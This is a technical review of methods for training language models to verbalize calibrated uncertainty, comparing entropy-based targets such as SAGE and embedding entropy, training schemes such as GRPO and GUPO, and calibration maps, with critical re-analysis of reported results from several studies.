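Von Neumann entropy is concave, so a mixture of answer sets never has less entropy than the sets have on average. The aleatoric part therefore can't be negative. The paper's example is the question of who has won the most World Series in baseball, which could mean a team or a player. If the model always answers "The New York Yankees" when asked for a team and "Yogi Berra" when asked for a player, each version has an entropy of 0, so any entropy in the combined answers comes from the ambiguity.

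All targets based on agreement assign high uncertainty to questions with several good answers, and this split could help with that problem. A model trained on the epistemic part alone would not learn to doubt either baseball answer. However, the clarified questions require far more sampling, with up to 100 answers per question instead of ten.

The measure also predicted errors well, but most of its improvement over semantic entropy comes from rephrasing the questions. For this test, GPT-4o rephrased each question five times without changing its meaning. Another method, input clarification ensembling, also gathers answers to several versions of a question but groups those answers into clusters. Comparing the two methods therefore nearly isolates the effect of the embeddings. The table gives AUROC values for 300 questions per dataset.

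| | Phi-4: TriviaQA | Natural Questions | LLaMA 4: TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, original question | 0.847 | 0.762 | 0.716 | 0.702 |
| Several versions, clusters | 0.895 | 0.819 | 0.828 | 0.749 |
| Several versions, embeddings | 0.919 | 0.816 | 0.848 | 0.750 |

Embeddings added about two points on TriviaQA and nothing on Natural Questions. With only 300 questions per dataset, the TriviaQA gain could be partly due to chance.

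### Training a model on calibrated entropy

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, turned the spectral measure into a training target. They used the plain version, with samples of the original question and no clarifications, in three stages:

1. The untrained model answers each question several times at a temperature of 1, and the researchers compute the von Neumann entropy of the embedded answers.
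2. Platt scaling, which fits a curve to labelled examples, converts the entropy into a probability that the model's answer is wrong.
3. GRPO trains the model to state that probability. The prompt contains the question and an answer that the model gave earlier, and the model writes one or two sentences on why the answer might be right or wrong, followed by a number.

If the model states an uncertainty of $u$ and the target is $u_{\text{cal}}$, the reward is

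$$R = 1 - \max(0.05,\ |u - u_{\text{cal}}|)$$

For a target of 0.40, stating 0.38 or 0.44 scores the maximum of 0.95, 0.60 scores 0.80, and 0.90 scores 0.50. Training changes only a low-rank adapter, which the user can switch on after the model has answered, so the answers stay the same.

The absolute distance is safer here than with right-or-wrong labels, where it pushes a model to state 0 or 1, but it can still distort the figures. Suppose the model can't tell apart three questions whose targets are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. Stating 0.1 earns the highest average reward, although the average target is 0.3. A squared distance would lead the model to state 0.3 and so preserve more of the calibration from the second stage.

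Jenane and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 18,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For comparison, they trained the same model with a Brier reward, which is one minus the squared distance between the stated uncertainty and the correctness label. They tested both models on 2,000 other questions from the same two datasets and on GSM8K math problems. The Spearman column shows the correlation between stated uncertainty and the entropy-based target.

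| | TriviaQA and Natural Questions: ECE | AUROC | Spearman | GSM8K: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, number only | 0.420 | 0.519 | 0.03 | 0.322 | 0.538 |
| Untrained, with reflection | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.17 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
| Brier reward | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.52 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Entropy reward | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.67 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

Calibration error under the entropy reward was less than half that under the Brier reward on familiar types of question, and about 90% lower on mathematics. The Brier reward was slightly better at ranking answers on both tests. Its 0.019 advantage on the familiar types may arise because its label describes the answer in the prompt, whereas the entropy target describes only the question. This mismatch probably does little harm here, because the researchers generated the answers at a temperature of 0.1, which mostly produces the model's most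 common answer.

### Is the entropy responsible for the improvement?

The Spearman correlations don't help to decide between the rewards, because they compare each model's statements with a target that only the entropy-trained model was trained to match. That model should score higher whether or not the target is good.

The calibration results are more relevant, but they reflect two changes at once. Entropy ranks the questions, and Platt scaling uses an answer key to turn the ranking into probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues reached a similar ECE by correcting plain answer frequencies, which makes it doubtful that embeddings are necessary, although they used different models and questions. A fair test would apply the same scaling and training to answer frequency and semantic entropy, but Jenane and colleagues didn't include those targets. Shi and colleagues compared targets under a single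 training method, without Platt scaling, and found that embedding entropy left stated uncertainty with a Spearman correlation of −0.01 on multiple-choice questions.

Platt scaling also can't fix a bad ranking, because it preserves the order of the scores. If the embedding model makes Group 1 look more uncertain than Group 4, the calibrated target will too.

The Brier reward's calibration error of 0.157 on familiar questions is surprisingly high, given how well Damani and colleagues' related reward worked with another version of Qwen2.5-7B. One possible cause is the way GRPO rescales rewards. All 16 statements in a group concern the same answer, so they share one correctness label. Suppose half of them state an uncertainty of 0.6 and half state 0.8, about a type of answer that is wrong 70% of the time:

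| | Reward for 0.6 | Reward for 0.8 | Rescaled values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong (70%) | 0.84 | 0.96 | −1, +1 |
| The answer is right (30%) | 0.64 | 0.36 | +1, −1 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.78 | −0.4, +0.4 |

The two statements earn the same average reward, as they should, because both are 0.1 away from the truth. But dividing by the standard deviation within each group discards the size of the penalties, leaving only their direction. The model then learns to prefer 0.8, and even higher values in later rounds. The entropy reward largely avoids this because its target doesn't jump between 0 and 1 from one question to the next. If this explanation is right, leaving out the division would improve the Brier reward's calibration, and much of the entropy target's apparent advantage would disappear. The effect should be weaker for Damani and colleagues, whose groups usually contain both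 right and wrong answers.

The result on mathematics also needs a second test, because a model can achieve a low ECE by stating the same uncertainty for every answer, provided it matches the overall error rate. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average stated uncertainty and the actual error rate, so the entropy-trained model's average must have been within about 0.03 of its error rate on GSM8K, which its training on trivia and search queries didn't guarantee. Its AUROC of 0.667 means that the individual figures separated right from wrong answers only moderately well. The results don't include a Brier score, which would have distinguished informative individual figures from a constant near the error rate.

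All these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model. Jenane and colleagues don't report the number of samples, the embedding model or the kernel width they used. Those choices determine the scale of the entropies used to compute the targets, and partly determine how they rank.

### Predicting a distribution over meanings

A single entropy discards almost everything in the matrix of similarities, including which answers the model gave. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of that information by training a small second network, the student, to predict where the answers will lie in embedding space. The student has 0.6 million to 10 million parameters. Its input is the language model's internal state at the end of the question, before the model starts its answer.

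The student describes the answers as a mixture of up to ten bell-shaped clouds:

$$q(z \mid h) = \sum_{k} \pi_k(h)\,\mathcal{N}\left(z;\ \mu_k(h),\ \sigma_k^2(h)\right)$$

Here $h$ is the internal state, $z$ is the embedding of a possible answer, and each cloud has a weight $\pi_k$, a centre $\mu_k$ and a width $\sigma_k$ in each dimension. Training requires no answer key. The language model answers each of 4,000 questions 32 times, and the student learns to maximize the probability of those answers' embeddings.

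The spread of the mixture measures uncertainty about the question. Phillips and colleagues quantify it with an order-2 Rényi entropy, $-\log\int q(z)^2\,dz$, which is low when two random draws tend to land close together. Unlike Shannon entropy, it has an exact formula for such mixtures. The density at a single point gives a separate score for a particular answer, so "A" and "B" in Group 3 can now have different scores.

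Averaged over seven language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the entropy that the student predicted from the question alone predicted errors on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.708, compared with 0.699 for the spread measured directly from the 32 sampled embeddings. The student did better on four of the seven models. Phillips and colleagues attribute this partly to stable errors, where a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Identical answers have a spread of 0 however many are sampled, but the student generalizes from similar questions and may still predict some spread. A model that learns to state embedding entropy in words might benefit in the same way.

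Semantic entropy was much better than either, at 0.804. Part of the gap comes from compressing the embeddings to 16 dimensions to make them easier to predict. With 128 dimensions, the spread of the samples reached 0.757, but the student did not improve, probably because 4,000 questions were too few to learn a more detailed distribution. Spread was measured as a standard deviation rather than von Neumann entropy, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about the target that Jenane and colleagues used. It does suggest that replacing clusters with embeddings can lose useful information even when the answers are short facts.

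As the example groups would predict, the student's scores for particular answers were poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.62. They were much better at distinguishing the model's answer to a question from a random answer to another question, with AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.99. Phillips and colleagues also had the student answer multiple-choice questions by picking the option with the highest density out of four. It chose correctly 29% to 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The language models answered 36% to 55% of the same questions correctly without seeing the options.

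## Adding answer identity to embedding similarity

If an embedding model places "1912" close to "1913", a model that picks between the two years at random gets a low uncertainty target. Shi and colleagues designed SAGE (Semantic-Answer Guided Entropy) to prevent this by comparing the final answers separately from the text around them. For two sampled responses $i$ and $j$, let $K^{\text{ling}}_{ij}$ be the similarity of their embeddings, and let $K^{\text{bin}}_{ij}$ be 1 if their answers are equivalent and 0 if they aren't. SAGE multiplies the first by an answer kernel built from the second:

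$$K_{ij} = K^{\text{ling}}_{ij}\left[c + (1-c)K^{\text{bin}}_{ij}\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 for equivalent answers and $c$ for different ones, so two different answers keep a fraction $c$ of their similarity. Shi and colleagues use $c = 0.8$ in their main experiments. The target is the von Neumann entropy of the resulting matrix, scaled from 0 to 1 as before.

Shi and colleagues judge equivalence by the rules they use to count answers: the same option letter, the same numerical value, mathematically equivalent formulas, or free text with the same meaning.

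With $c = 1$, the bracket is always 1, and SAGE is plain embedding entropy. A more general version of the formula raises each of the two factors to its own power, and Shi and colleagues leave both powers at 1. Setting the power on the embedding similarity to 0, with $c = 0$, would give scaled semantic entropy. The general formula therefore includes SAGE and both earlier targets as special cases.

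### The example groups under SAGE

In the following table, different answers have an embedding similarity of 0.9 and identical answers have 1. In Group 1, the three wordings of "Paris" have a similarity of 0.70, which corresponds to the invented distance of 0.6 used earlier.

| Group | $c=0$ | $c=0.8$ | $c=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one meaning, three wordings) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2 (six A, four B) | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
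| 3 (six A, four others) | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 4 (two years) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 5 (Sydney) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $c = 0.8$, the similarity between the two years in Group 4 falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and the target doubles from 0.09 to 0.18. This is still well below the 0.30 it would be if the two years had nothing in common. If four samples name four different options, the target rises from 0.25 to 0.54, compared with 1 under full separation.

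Group 1 doesn't change, because the answer kernel can only lower similarities. At the default setting, harmless variation in wording gets a higher target than an even split between two years. This could matter a good deal on mathematics, where the responses include worked solutions. If a model reaches the same result in ten differently worded solutions, SAGE counts the differences between them as uncertainty.

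Shi and colleagues give an example in which the answer kernel would reverse the direction of training. A model answers a multiple-choice question six times, choosing A three times, B twice and C once, and states uncertainties that average 0.22. If the options have a similarity of 0.9, embedding entropy gives a target of 0.15, so training would push the model to express less doubt. SAGE gives a target of 0.31, so training would push the model to express more doubt.

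The answer kernel also needs consistent judgements. With the lenient judge that matched three dates inconsistently, the kernel has a negative eigenvalue of −0.41 at $c = 0$ and −0.07 at $c = 0.8$. A high floor reduces the problem but does not remove it.

### Training only the words that state uncertainty

Shi and colleagues train with a method of their own, Group-Uncertainty Preference Optimization (GUPO). It works as follows:

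1. The untrained model answers each question 20 times, and the researchers compute a target $t$ from these samples.
2. A first round of supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to write its answer and its uncertainty in a fixed format.
3. The model then writes eight responses to each training question. Each consists of an answer part $z_i$ and a statement of uncertainty $v_i$, whose numerical value is $u_i$.
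4. Each response gets a weight that is larger the closer $u_i$ is to the target:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp\left(-(u_i-t)^2/T\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-(u_j-t)^2/T\right)}$$

5. Training minimises the following loss, where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the statement after it has written the answer:

$$L = -\sum_i w_i \log \pi(v_i \mid x, z_i)$$

The loss covers only the statement of uncertainty, so it doesn't directly reward the model for changing its reasoning or its answer. This suits a target that describes the untrained model's answers, because the labels would become out of date if the model learned to answer differently.

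The setting $T$ determines how selective the training is. The earlier example had a target of 0.60 and stated uncertainties of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. At $T = 1$ the weights are 0.24, 0.25, 0.26 and 0.26, so training would reinforce all four statements almost equally. At $T = 0.01$ the weights are 0.00, 0.01, 0.72 and 0.27.

Unlike GRPO, GUPO still changes the model when all the responses state the same number. If all eight responses state 0%, each gets a weight of 1/8, and the update makes "0%" more probable even if the target is 60%. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model limits this effect, but a model that has stopped varying its statements could have trouble recovering.

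On MATH-500, Shi and colleagues trained for only about eight updates, using 16 questions per update and 0.3 of a pass through the 400 training questions. Part of the improvement over a model with no training may therefore come from the first stage, which was meant only to teach the format.

### Which way the floor should move the target

Shi and colleagues argue that setting $c = 0$ separates answers too sharply and collapses the scale of the target, leaving too little for the model to learn from. However, lowering $c$ in the formula as printed can only raise the target or leave it unchanged.

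This follows from a result in *On majorization and Schur products* (Bapat and Sunder, 1985) about sums of the form $\sum_k D_k A D_k^*$, where $A$ is a Hermitian matrix (symmetric, if real). If $\sum_k D_kD_k^* = \sum_k D_k^*D_k = I$, the eigenvalues of $A$ majorize those of the sum. This means that the two sets of eigenvalues have the same total, but for any $m$, the $m$ largest eigenvalues of the sum add up to no more than the $m$ largest of $A$. The eigenvalues of the sum are therefore at least as even as those of $A$, so their entropy is at least as high.

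If the $D_k$ are diagonal, the sum is the entrywise product of $A$ and a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. The condition then holds exactly when that matrix has ones on its diagonal. The answer kernel meets both requirements if the equivalence judgements are consistent. In Group 4, the two nonzero eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05 without the answer kernel, 0.86 and 0.14 at $c = 0.8$, and 0.50 each at $c = 0$.

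*Some majorization inequalities induced by Schur products in Euclidean Jordan algebras* (Gowda, 2019) gives a version that compares two such products. It applies if dividing one multiplier by the other, entry by entry, gives a matrix that meets the same conditions. Dividing the answer kernel for $c = 0.2$ by the one for $c = 0.8$ gives 1 for equivalent answers and 0.25 for different ones, which is the answer kernel for $c = 0.25$. So reducing $c$ never lowers the entropy of any sample group, or the average entropy across groups.

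The results that Shi and colleagues report for MATH-500 go in the opposite direction:

| $c$ | Mean target | Standard deviation of targets | Mean stated uncertainty | Brier | ECE | Right among the 50 most confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.193 | 0.239 | 0.000 | 0.083 | 0.178 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 0.210 | 0.230 | 0.022 | 0.078 | 0.176 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.197 | 0.164 | 0.037 | 0.104 | 35 |
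| 0.8 | 0.377 | 0.162 | 0.347 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 37 |
| 0.9 | 0.420 | 0.155 | 0.427 | 0.019 | 0.015 | 34 |
| 1 | 0.470 | 0.154 | 0.497 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 36 |

If the mean is 0.470 at $c = 1$, it should be at least that high at $c = 0$, but the reported value is 0.193. Occasional mistakes by the equivalence test are very unlikely to explain a gap this large, so either the experiments used a different formula or the column shows something other than the entropy.

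One candidate is a weighted average of the two kernels, $cK^{\text{ling}} + (1-c)K^{\text{bin}}$, which would give semantic entropy at $c = 0$ and embedding entropy at $c = 1$. But von Neumann entropy is concave, so the mean entropy at $c = 0.5$ would have to be at least 0.33, halfway between the values at the two ends. The table has 0.275, which rules this formula out.

The column looks more like one minus the entropy. Under the printed formula, that quantity would rise with $c$, very slowly at first and then more and more steeply. The reported mean follows this pattern, increasing by 0.005 between $c = 0$ and $c = 0.1$ and by 0.050 between $c = 0.9$ and $c = 1$. This explanation also has a problem. The stated uncertainties follow the column, so the model would have learned to express the least doubt where its answers were most scattered. Its most confident answers should then be less accurate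 than average, but the 50 most confident answers at $c = 0.8$ are more accurate than the test set as a whole. Determining what the column contains would require the code that produced the table.

The targets at $c = 0$ have the largest standard deviation in the table, so they vary more between questions than the others do. This doesn't support the claim that hard separation collapses the target. The trained model's statements did collapse, and were all close to zero. If most targets in that run were near zero and a few were much higher, GUPO may have reinforced "0%" until the model stopped producing anything else. That would be a weakness in the training, which a different $T$ or a longer run might avoid, rather than a reason to let incompatible answers keep 80% of their similarity.

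### What the calibration scores measure

SAGE's Brier score of 0.020 on MATH-500 is too low to have been calculated by comparing stated confidence with whether each answer was correct. Of the 50 most confident answers, 13 are wrong, and of the next 30, 12 are right, so a score calculated that way would be at least 0.062.

The run with $c = 0$ shows that the scores measure agreement with the SAGE targets rather than with whether answers were correct. That model always stated an uncertainty of about zero, so its confidence was always about 1. Measured against right and wrong answers, its Brier score and ECE would both equal its error rate, but the published Brier score is 0.083 and the published ECE is 0.178. Measured against the SAGE targets, the ECE would be the mean target and the Brier score would be the mean of the squared targets. The reported means and standard deviations give an ECE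 of 0.193 and a Brier score of 0.095, close to the published scores. The small differences would be expected if the reported means cover more questions than the test set.

So the Brier score and ECE in this study measure how closely the model's stated uncertainty matches its training target, and a poor target can be easy to learn. If the target hardly varied, the model would score very well by learning a single number. At $c = 0.8$, stating the mean target for every question would give a Brier score of about 0.026, so the trained model's 0.020 is only slightly better than a constant. Shi and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem when they call the low calibration error at $c = 0$ misleading.

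### Four targets under the same training

The most useful experiment in the study keeps GUPO fixed and changes only the target, comparing SAGE with maximum answer frequency, semantic entropy and embedding entropy on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The last two columns give accuracy among the 80% and the 50% of answers with the least stated uncertainty.

| Benchmark | Target | Brier | ECE | Spearman | Top 80% | Top 50% |
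|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Maximum frequency | 0.184 | 0.301 | 0.210 | 18.8% | 24.0% |
| | Semantic entropy | 0.214 | 0.316 | 0.090 | 18.8% | 18.0% |
| | Embedding entropy | 0.068 | 0.205 | −0.010 | 16.3% | 18.0% |
| | SAGE | 0.037 | 0.113 | 0.572 | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| MATH-500 | Maximum frequency | 0.155 | 0.252 | 0.515 | 58.8% | 70.0% |
| | Semantic entropy | 0.190 | 0.282 | 0.426 | 57.5% | 72.0% |
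| | Embedding entropy | 0.021 | 0.035 | 0.451 | 58.8% | 72.0% |
| | SAGE | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.463 | 61.3% | 74.0% |
| TriviaQA | Maximum frequency | 0.158 | 0.252 | 0.296 | 50.2% | 54.0% |
| | Semantic entropy | 0.153 | 0.247 | 0.404 | 48.0% | 54.0% |
| | Embedding entropy | 0.123 | 0.227 | 0.268 | 49.0% | 52.0% |
| | SAGE | 0.055 | 0.031 | 0.617 | 50.6% | 65.0% |

The Brier and ECE columns can't show which target is best, for the reason just given. On MMLU-Pro, for example, embedding entropy has the second-best scores in both columns, but its Spearman correlation is about zero, so the model had learned the general level of the target and nothing about which questions were uncertain.

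Spearman correlation doesn't depend on the scale, but the appendix that defines the metrics doesn't specify whether this correlation compares stated uncertainty with the target or with correctness. The accuracies suggest the target. For SAGE on TriviaQA, suppose every answer in the least confident fifth is wrong, the most favourable case, and accuracy is constant within each of the other bands. The correlation between confidence and correctness would then be 0.49, but the reported figure is 0.617. The same calculation for MMLU-Pro gives 0.48, against a reported 0.572. Correlation with correctness could reach the reported values only if the model also ordered its answers very well within each band. If Spearman does use the target, it too measures how well the model learned what it was taught, although a model that always states the same uncertainty can no longer score well.

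The accuracy of the more confident answers is therefore the only measure that certainly depends on whether the answers are right. The paper describes these columns as accuracy above a stated confidence of 80%, 60% or 50%. This can't be correct, because the model trained with $c = 0$ was always fully confident, so all three groups would contain the same questions and have the same accuracy. Its accuracies are 56.2%, 56.7% and 60.0%, which match 45 of 80, 34 of 60 and 30 of 50. The columns must therefore refer to the most confident 80, 60 and 50 of the 100 test questions.

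With a good target, the most confident half of answers should be clearly more accurate than the answers just below it. The next table compares the top half with the following 30%, whose accuracy follows from the two columns above.

| Target | MMLU-Pro: top half | next 30% | MATH-500: top half | next 30% | TriviaQA: top half | next 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum frequency | 24% | 10% | 70% | 40% | 54% | 44% |
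| Semantic entropy | 18% | 20% | 72% | 33% | 54% | 38% |
| Embedding entropy | 18% | 13% | 72% | 37% | 52% | 44% |
| SAGE | 57% | 15% | 74% | 40% | 65% | 27% |

On MATH-500, the four targets are practically tied. Their top halves contain 35, 36, 36 and 37 right answers, and the standard error on a count of 37 out of 50 is about three. Setting $c = 0.8$ is also practically tied with plain embedding entropy, beating it by one question. Shi and colleagues ran every experiment with a single random seed, and they report a Spearman correlation for SAGE on this benchmark of 0.513 in their text but 0.463 in their table. A difference between targets no larger than that discrepancy is weak evidence that one is better.

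TriviaQA provides the best evidence for SAGE. In the top half of the test set (200 of 400 questions), SAGE has about 22 more right answers than the next-best targets. It also has the widest gap in accuracy between the top half and the answers below it. But SAGE does no better than maximum frequency in the top 80%, where they are right 50.6% and 50.2% of the time, respectively. SAGE therefore helps only users who are willing to discard about half of the answers.

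### The large lead on MMLU-Pro

SAGE's biggest lead is on MMLU-Pro, where the most confident half of its answers is 33 percentage points more accurate than with any other target. Most of that lead probably comes from which questions or answers each model was tested on.

Shi and colleagues write that they tested all methods on the same pool of answers. If so, the share of right answers in the pool must be the same in every row. With embedding entropy, 16.3% of the top 80% are right, so at most 33% of the pool is right, even if every answer in the bottom fifth is right. With SAGE, 41.2% of the top 80% are right, so at least 33% of the pool is right, even if every answer in the bottom fifth is wrong. The two rows are compatible only if the bottom fifth was entirely right under embedding entropy and entirely wrong under SAGE.

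The rounding of the figures also suggests that SAGE was tested on a different set of questions from the other three targets. All nine accuracies for those three correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 80, 60 and 50, as they would if the top 80%, 60% and 50% were taken from 100 test questions. SAGE's figures don't fit 100 questions, but they do fit the 800 that the paper describes. If the smaller set was harder, or if the models' answers were worse in those runs, the other targets would look bad however well they ranked the answers.

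Comparisons within a row avoid most of this problem, and SAGE does well there too. Its top half is nearly four times as accurate as the next 30%. Maximum frequency also shows a difference, 24% against 10%, but that is only 12 right answers out of 50 and 3 out of 30. Semantic entropy and embedding entropy show little or no difference. So SAGE probably taught the model to rank its answers on multiple-choice questions, but the experiment can't show how much better it is than counting the answers.

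It also can't show that the soft floor is responsible, because Shi and colleagues varied $c$ on MATH-500, where the choice of target makes hardly any difference. A useful test would compare $c$ at 0, 0.8 and 1 on the other two benchmarks.

### Larger models

Shi and colleagues repeated the MATH-500 experiment with larger Qwen2.5 models and compared SAGE training with simply asking the untrained model for its uncertainty.

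| Model size | Right among the 80 most confident: untrained | SAGE | Right among the 50 most confident: untrained | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45 | 49 | 33 | 37 |
| 3 billion | 49 | 50 | 31 | 34 |
| 7 billion | 47 | 45 | 33 | 35 |

The improvements are small and shrink as the model grows, and the largest model did slightly worse on the top 80. Brier score and ECE changed much more. For the smallest model, ECE fell from 0.546 to 0.024, but this again measures distance from the SAGE target.

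Shi and colleagues present such results as a reduction in overconfidence, but the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model seems to have been underconfident on MATH-500. Its average stated uncertainty was 0.526 away from the average target of about 0.38. Uncertainty can't be negative, so the stated average must have been about 0.9. The model may have given its confidence instead of its uncertainty, which a small model could easily do because uncertainty is the less familiar of the two. Prompting for confidence instead might have removed much of the error without any training.

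### Stable errors and answer extraction

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE does not address stable errors such as the ten "Sydney" answers. If the model had varied the wording of those answers, the target would be higher, but the same variation would raise it equally for a correct answer. Shi and colleagues recommend using SAGE alongside calibration to correctness and external fact-checking.

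A second model could provide such a check. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that when a model's samples agree with each other, other models disagree with its answer more often when it is wrong than when it is right. A model that answered "Canberra" would expose the error in Group 5, and the comparison needs only the models' text output. Adding this disagreement to the target would give users a useful warning, but the stated uncertainty would no longer describe the model's own consistency.

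The other limit Shi and colleagues acknowledge is that SAGE depends on finding the final answer in each response and comparing it correctly. Option letters are easy to compare, but open-ended answers often have no clear boundary between a different answer and a more detailed one. A test that treats "Honolulu, Hawaii" and "Hawaii" as different answers would lower their similarity by a fifth, although they don't conflict. The soft floor helps here because a mistaken judgement distorts the similarity less at $c = 0.8$ than at $c = 0$. This is a better argument for the floor than the supposed collapse of the scale.

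Models that reason first may also fail to reach an answer. On MMLU-Pro, each sampled response was limited to 320 tokens, including both the reasoning and the chosen option. A response that is cut off before the model chooses an option has no letter to compare. If the equivalence test treats all such responses as matching, a model that never finishes looks consistent. If it treats them all as different, the model looks more uncertain than its completed answers would suggest.

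## Turning a score into a confidence the model learns to say

In Group 4, where ten answers split evenly between two years, the uncertainty is 0.50 by maximum answer frequency, 0.30 by scaled semantic entropy and 0.18 by SAGE. At most one of the years can be right, so a model that picks between them at random is wrong at least half the time. Neither 0.30 nor 0.18 can therefore be the probability of an error, and 0.50 is only a lower limit. Researchers convert scores to probabilities by using questions with known answers to fit a map from each score to its error rate. They put the converted figure in the training text, and the model then has to learn to write it.

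### Two ways to fit the map

Platt scaling, which Jenane and colleagues applied to embedding entropy, puts the score $s$ through an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(As+B)}}$$

The fit chooses $A$ and $B$ to make the labelled outcomes as probable as possible. Suppose the labelled set has 100 questions with a scaled semantic entropy of 0, of which the model gets 20 wrong, and 100 with an entropy of 0.5, of which it gets 70 wrong. The curve with $A = 4.47$ and $B = -1.39$ passes through both error rates. For the example groups it gives these values:

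| Group | Scaled semantic entropy | Fitted chance of error | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ("Paris") | 0 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 52% |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 27% |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 51% |
| 5 ("Sydney") | 0 | 0.20 | 80% |

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It starts from the share of right answers at each score, and wherever that share drops as the score rises, it merges the neighbours and gives them their joint average. Here it is with 20 answers at each of five frequencies:

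| Answer frequency | Right out of 20 | Share right | Fitted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 8 | 40% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 30% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 12 | 60% | 60% |
| 1.0 | 18 | 90% | 90% |

Answers scored 0.6 were right less often than answers scored 0.4, so the two sets merge, with 14 right out of 40. In Group 2, "A" and "B" would now both get 35%.

Isotonic regression can follow a curve that isn't S-shaped, but it needs more data. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) compared four maps on three kinds of confidence score. Platt scaling had the lowest error in five of the six comparisons, and isotonic regression was unstable when the labelled set was small.

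A developer could also train the model on raw scores and fit the map to its stated confidence afterwards. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) reports that this kind of correction greatly reduces calibration error and combines well with fine-tuning. But the model would still write its uncorrected confidence, such as "95%", and a separate program would have to replace the number before a user saw it. Correcting the training labels instead makes that program unnecessary.

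Neither map can separate "Sydney" from "Paris", because each assigns the same confidence to all questions with the same score. A confidence of 80% makes the model sound a little less certain of "Sydney", which it repeats even though it is wrong, but is too low for "Paris", which is right and never varies.

### Why the map changed the ranking

Hager and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama on SocialIQA with and without the isotonic step. AUROC was 0.784 with it and 0.680 without it. The gap is odd because AUROC depends only on order, which these maps are supposed to preserve. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), for example, Platt scaling had a positive slope in all 22 combinations of model and task, so it never changed which answers ranked higher. Isotonic regression can create ties, which may raise AUROC slightly.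 But in the example above, merging 0.4 and 0.6 raises it only from 0.790 to 0.798, much less than the 0.104 gap on SocialIQA.

The more likely cause is the next step, which sorts the values into five bins of equal width, each with its own phrase. Suppose most answers have frequencies of 0.85, 0.95 or 1.0, and these are correct 45%, 65% and 85% of the time, respectively. Without the map, all of them fall in the top bin and get "very high confidence", so the training text contains no difference for the model to learn. The map replaces each frequency with the matching accuracy, so the answers get "medium", "high" and "very high" instead.

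Other results fit this explanation. Two smaller models in the same study were already well calibrated, so the map would have moved few of their answers into a different bin, and it made almost no difference (0.804 against 0.800 for one, 0.751 either way for the other). Steyvers and colleagues used percentages instead of five phrases, and models trained on raw frequencies learned ranking about as well as those trained on corrected ones. Hager and colleagues didn't test the bins separately. One test would be to divide the raw frequencies into five bins with equal numbers of answers. If that restored the AUROC, the answer key would not have been needed for the ranking.

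The map can also make results worse. FLAN-T5, which had seen the calibration questions in earlier training, reached 0.873 with the map and 0.883 without it. The map may also be unnecessary when a model's own confidence is already accurate. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2025), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, found that their models assessed their own predictions well, and that fine-tuning on this confidence produced calibrated phrases, particularly for answers with a single claim.

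### Enough examples of doubt

Accurate labels are no use if nearly all of them are the same. This is why AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 in the preregistered run of *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Jon-Paul Cacioli's study of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, which removed all 729 questions on which every sample was wrong. Of the remaining questions, 87% were labeled "95%", the highest label, so a model could match most of the labels by writing "95%" every time. The study's decision rule required stopping at that point.

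The exploratory run on all 2,000 questions reached 0.774. A simple classifier applied to the untrained model's internal state had reached 0.805, so the information was there before training, and the new labels mostly taught the model to put it into words. The labels use the answer key to count correct samples, so the result is little evidence about training on agreement alone.

Imitation helps explain why this model wrote almost nothing but "5%" and "95%", and why both figures were too extreme. If 60% of the questions that look alike to the model are labeled 95% and the other 40% are labeled 5%, the average label is 59%, but greedy decoding outputs the more common label, 95%.

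Another remedy is to balance the labels. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 responses from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to each of about 37,000 mathematics questions. They labeled each response with the average of its own correctness and the accuracy of all 50 responses to that question. Because 61% of the labels were exactly 0 or 1, they kept only 349 responses for each of 100 label values.

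| Labels | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Share of answers with the commonest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.142 | 0.173 | 0.799 | 29% |
| Unbalanced | 0.164 | 0.166 | 0.817 | 62% |

(The caption names a single test set, but the balanced row matches the paper's average over eight mathematics benchmarks.) Balancing gave the model a much wider range of confidence values, but made the Brier score and the ranking slightly worse. Wang and colleagues wanted the wider range for a later stage of reinforcement learning, and balancing makes sense as preparation for that stage.

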